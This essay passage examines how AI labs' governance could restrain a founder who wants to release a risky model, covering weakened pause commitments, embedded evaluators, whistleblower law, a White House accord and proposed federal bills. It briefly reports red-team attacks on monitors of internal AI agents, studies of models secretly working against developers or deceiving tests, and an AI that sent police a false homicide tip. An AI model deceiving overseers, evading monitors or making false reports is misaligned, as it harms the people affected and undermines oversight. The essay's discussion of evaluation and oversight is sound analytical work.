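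Meanwhile, Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used to commit the company to pause on its own if it approached certain danger limits. Under version 3.0, the company will only consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A reasonable argument for Anthropic loosening its safety rule is that if the most careful lab stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a company with weaker safeguards. But this argument concerns competitors, not the size of the danger. New evidence that the danger was smaller than people had thought would be an innocent reason to loosen a safety rule, yet in the first half of 2026 the evidence from Mythos suggested it was larger. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic changed the rule just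 before it would have applied, because outsiders do not know how close the models then in training were to the limits.

Together, the two decisions moved Anthropic away from procedural authority. Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and the restriction covered only that model. The old promise would have applied to later models too, including under leaders with worse judgement. Outsiders now have to rely more on the leaders' judgement.

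### Google DeepMind and Meta

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has a well-documented case in which a reviewer stopped a model that management wanted to release. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It recommended that the lab appoint an executive responsible for risk and submit to independent audits.

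There is better evidence about Google's ban on military uses of its AI, which the company reversed between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made similar reversals. Employees at Google DeepMind objected to military contracts, and the reviewers mention complaints of retaliation. Page and Brin controlled about half of Alphabet's votes before and after the reversal, so their control alone cannot explain it.

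Demis Hassabis's reputation did not prevent the reversal either, though he may have agreed with it. The reviewers saw a gap between his public warnings about AI and Google's political behaviour, calling the company "largely uncooperative on policy". One would expect such a gap when a founder is respected but lacks control, because he can add to the company's credibility but cannot commit it to anything.

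Meta's weak point is its treatment of people who speak out. Its written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Such an agreement still binds people after they leave, much as OceanGate's non-disclosure agreement gave it grounds to sue David Lochridge. Meta's safety framework also gives the company's board no power over releases.

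Meta has improved in other respects. It gave outside evaluators early access to several versions of its model Muse Spark, and told the institute that it was preparing a channel for employees to report catastrophic risks anonymously. The channel would help employees who feared dismissal, but would do less for someone whose warning reached Zuckerberg and failed to persuade him.

### Competition and the promise to pause

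According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached danger limits. This is the closest thing to a test of the rival explanation, that market pressure moves every lab the same way. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the commitments in its earlier versions. xAI is not on the list, but it had little to weaken because it had no procedure linking its thresholds to its releases.

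All four labs weakened their safety promises, although one is a non-profit's subsidiary (OpenAI), one has a trust (Anthropic), one is a division of a conventional corporation, and one is under one man's control (Meta). If founder control were the main cause, OpenAI and Anthropic should have kept their promises more firmly than Meta did.

This fits Lévesque's argument, made for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, that the labs all "move to the beat of the market" whatever their structure. She notes that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the same research, Lévesque (2026) expects share offerings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although they also give outsiders new ways to influence the labs, such as shareholder activism and the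 disclosures that securities law requires.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, describes it as the gradual loss of a company's social purpose under market pressure and lax legal limits. The article also raises the question of whether AI companies made a mistake by concentrating on weakening their shareholders. Suppliers and employees can apply pressure too, as they did in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Special voting rights protect a founder from a shareholder revolt, but they don't stop customers from leaving, staff from resigning or a rival from launching first.

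The labs' promises show how competition can trap labs whose leaders would like to slow down. If each lab will pause only when all the others do, none has a reason to go first, although once all had paused, none would have a reason to restart. So far, none has paused. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing down, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause, but only if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stop together under terms that each can verify. The institute points out that these proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. For this reason, its reviewers want each lab to promise to pause alone, even though a lab that kept such a promise might fall behind its competitors.

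Still, four similar retreats are weaker evidence for the market explanation than they appear. The labs watch one another, so a retreat by the one with the strongest reputation for safety may have made it easier for the others to follow. All of them face fierce competition, so there is no frontier lab without it to compare them with. The evidence would be more convincing if competition had increased for one lab and only that lab had then weakened its rule.

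Lévesque's claim that the labs always resolve such conflicts in favour of money is also too strong. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. But a lab that gives up revenue to defend a rule can still be unable to see whether its customers respect the rule's purpose. In June an interviewer asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

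Market pressure also doesn't explain the gap between a B and an F. xAI was trying to catch up with stronger rivals, which may have made safety work seem optional, but Meta was behind too and its grade improved. Musk, the world's richest man, depended less on nervous investors than most chief executives do, yet his lab came last of the five.

What a founder wants may explain more of that distance. Research on workplace injuries has found that a powerful chief executive can make safety policies more effective, and presumably the same power can make neglect more thorough. If so, founder control would widen the differences between labs' safety records without making them worse on average, and a comparison of average grades would miss the effect. Five labs are also too few to test this idea. A founder's public statements don't help much in predicting how he will use his power. Musk supported SB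 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable AI models, but his company later launched Grok 4 without a safety report.

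## Which arrangements could bind a founder who disagrees?

Because a founder's intentions are hard to predict, a safety check has to work even when the founder disagrees. Suppose a founder wants to release a model, a reviewer inside the company objects, and the founder can dismiss the reviewer. Whether an arrangement would help depends on who appoints and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer can see and whom they can tell, and whether they can stop the release.

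### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access inside a lab. In October 2026 Anthropic let in six people from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and report their conclusions.

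OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

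The terms differ considerably. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays and appoints | METR employs the evaluators; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce employs them and takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each person |
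| What they can see | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Whom they can tell | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions and only about released models; the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, in full |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No, but the committee can |

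In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says it does not have this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. A reviewer not on the approved list would therefore alert the company by asking Apollo for help. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

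Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this rule and another that helps offset it by letting Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

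Anthropic gives evaluators wider access but has already made heavy use of its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject. Anthropic itself decides whether material fits an agreed category for redaction.

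A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So if METR objected to a release, it could probably say so publicly, but the founder could answer that METR had not shown its evidence. METR has the right to disclose the redactions, so readers could at least see who had withheld the evidence.

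Other critics doubt that METR is independent at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from the work under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the most serious objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, still applies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove a government examiner.

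METR is unlikely to close if it loses access to one lab, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the field had no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

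Embedded evaluators are already good at finding faults. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. But no evaluator at either lab can stop a release. Transluce sees less than METR does at Anthropic, but it has a direct route to a committee that can stop one. To stop a release at Anthropic, METR would have to persuade the executives, the board or the public.

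A founder could wait for an evaluator's agreement to expire and not renew it, rather than dismiss the evaluator. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks and Apollo's four months.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

The reviewer might do better to go to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, too late to protect Devin Kim, whom xAI had dismissed the previous September. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is real. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

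Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the law also requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share its contents with their directors every quarter.

SB 53 would therefore make it expensive for the founder to dismiss the reviewer, but it would not delay the model's launch, because a court would probably rule long afterward. The law's list of people whom an employee may safely tell also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say the company objected to their dealings with outside safety organizations.

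The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor, and those who won could get their jobs back. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill requires officials to act on a warning. David Lochridge reported his concerns about OceanGate to a regulator under a similar law, but nobody inspected the submersible.

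### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

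Under the accord, the founder's company finds its own auditor, and its board is the highest authority. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can replace their boards, so the accord adds the least constraint where founders have the most control. It could help at a lab whose directors are independent of the chief executive, because directors who had received a critical audit could not later claim they were unaware of the problems.

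A company could also sign the accord and still punish staff for talking to outsiders. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and Koch, Turner and Scorah point out that the company dismissed the three safety researchers two days later.

The government has since become somewhat firmer. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to police in Philadelphia, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that a White House task force responded by declaring it "not optional" for companies to report security incidents and repair the harm. But this duty begins only after something has gone wrong, so it would not help a reviewer who wants to prevent a release. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Its value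 to the reviewer would depend on whether it could order a delay.

### Government power to block a model

A regulator with legal powers could enter the building without the founder's permission, and its staff could refuse him without losing their jobs. The US government showed that it can override a lab's leaders in June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, but that order came only after the launch.

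*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 piece in the newsletter Transformer, compared three proposals pending in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens while the founder and the reviewer disagree. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would prohibit the release of an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which might make it harder for the regulator to justify a refusal.

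The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They could hear the reviewer's objection early, and the founder could not dismiss them. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others, which would give the founder a financial reason to listen. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the labs will probably have released several new models by then.

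Amodei (2026) outlined his own proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Stanton (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block commercial releases. It could also block training and internal use, which checks that apply only before a public release do not cover.

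Amodei's plan would bind founders, including those of his own company, much more tightly than anything now in force. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, since one company's defection could endanger the public. But how well the plan worked in the reviewer's case would depend on two details.

If the labs chose and paid the licensed testers, a tester known for rejecting models might lose customers. Boeing's part in certifying its own 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on checkers who depend on the company.

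The other detail is whether the founder could launch the model while the government was deciding. Amodei wants a clear administrative process, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. This is sensible, but if the founder could launch before the process ended, a regulator that decided against the model would have to recall it. The MONITOR Act avoids this problem by requiring approval first. Amodei's proposed waiting period would not solve it, because it would restrict the use of a new model to improve later ones, not the launch. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

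The standard of proof matters too. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch faced a similar demand for proof and could not meet it. Amodei's essay sets a lower standard, requiring only an unacceptable risk to the public.

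Perhaps none of this will become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. States could act sooner. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further.

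### Objections to binding the founder

Jesse Fried, a law professor who studies mission guardians, argues that directors who answer to nobody are also dangerous. A director who can halt a release to serve a mission can also halt it by mistake or out of vanity, and nobody may be able to correct the decision. Some of the evidence supports him. Few people could restrain Admiral Rickover, and OpenAI's directors explained Altman's dismissal badly in 2023.

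Yet those directors turned out to answer to the staff and Microsoft, and Anthropic's trustees have so far done too little, so guardians at AI labs have looked weak more often than tyrannical. If investors could remove the guardians, as Fried preferred at Anthropic, the guardians would answer to people who stand to profit from a release. They could instead serve a fixed term that ends early only if two separate authorities agree, like the one Rickover's successors serve. This would make them accountable without giving the founder or the investors control over them. Requiring them to publish their reasons would also help.

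Fried's concern applies to governments as well. An administration that had quarrelled with a lab, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, could misuse a power to block the lab's products. This is a good reason to let courts review these decisions, though a court could leave a block in place while it considered the case.

The best-supported objection is that strict procedure turns into box-ticking. NASA repeatedly issued waivers before Challenger, and all of them followed the rules. The labs' new commitments could have the same problem. OpenAI says its assessments fulfill the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the assessments fall well short of what Altman had promised, so a company can meet a loosely worded commitment while giving evaluators much less than they need.

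An audit can also test the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that an AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A founder could therefore get a valid certificate for a model, then release the model inside a much more capable agent. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman also warned that inconsistent evaluation methods make results hard to compare.

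The risk of box-ticking is a reason to give checkers more discretion rather than leave the decision to the founder. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder, ran the company's risk scoring himself, and it was also a box-ticking exercise. METR's agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect because it lets METR set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

A founder committed to safety may also need power to resist investors. The best recent evidence is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei revealed on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company went public. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A chief executive whom shareholders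 could easily remove might not have risked the delay.

But nobody has reported that Anthropic's investors objected, so the founders' votes may have made no difference. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though Altman has no special votes. A company can also protect a founder who wants to delay a model without letting him release one on his own authority. Its charter could forbid investors to dismiss a chief executive for a delay, and still require an independent committee's consent before he released a model.
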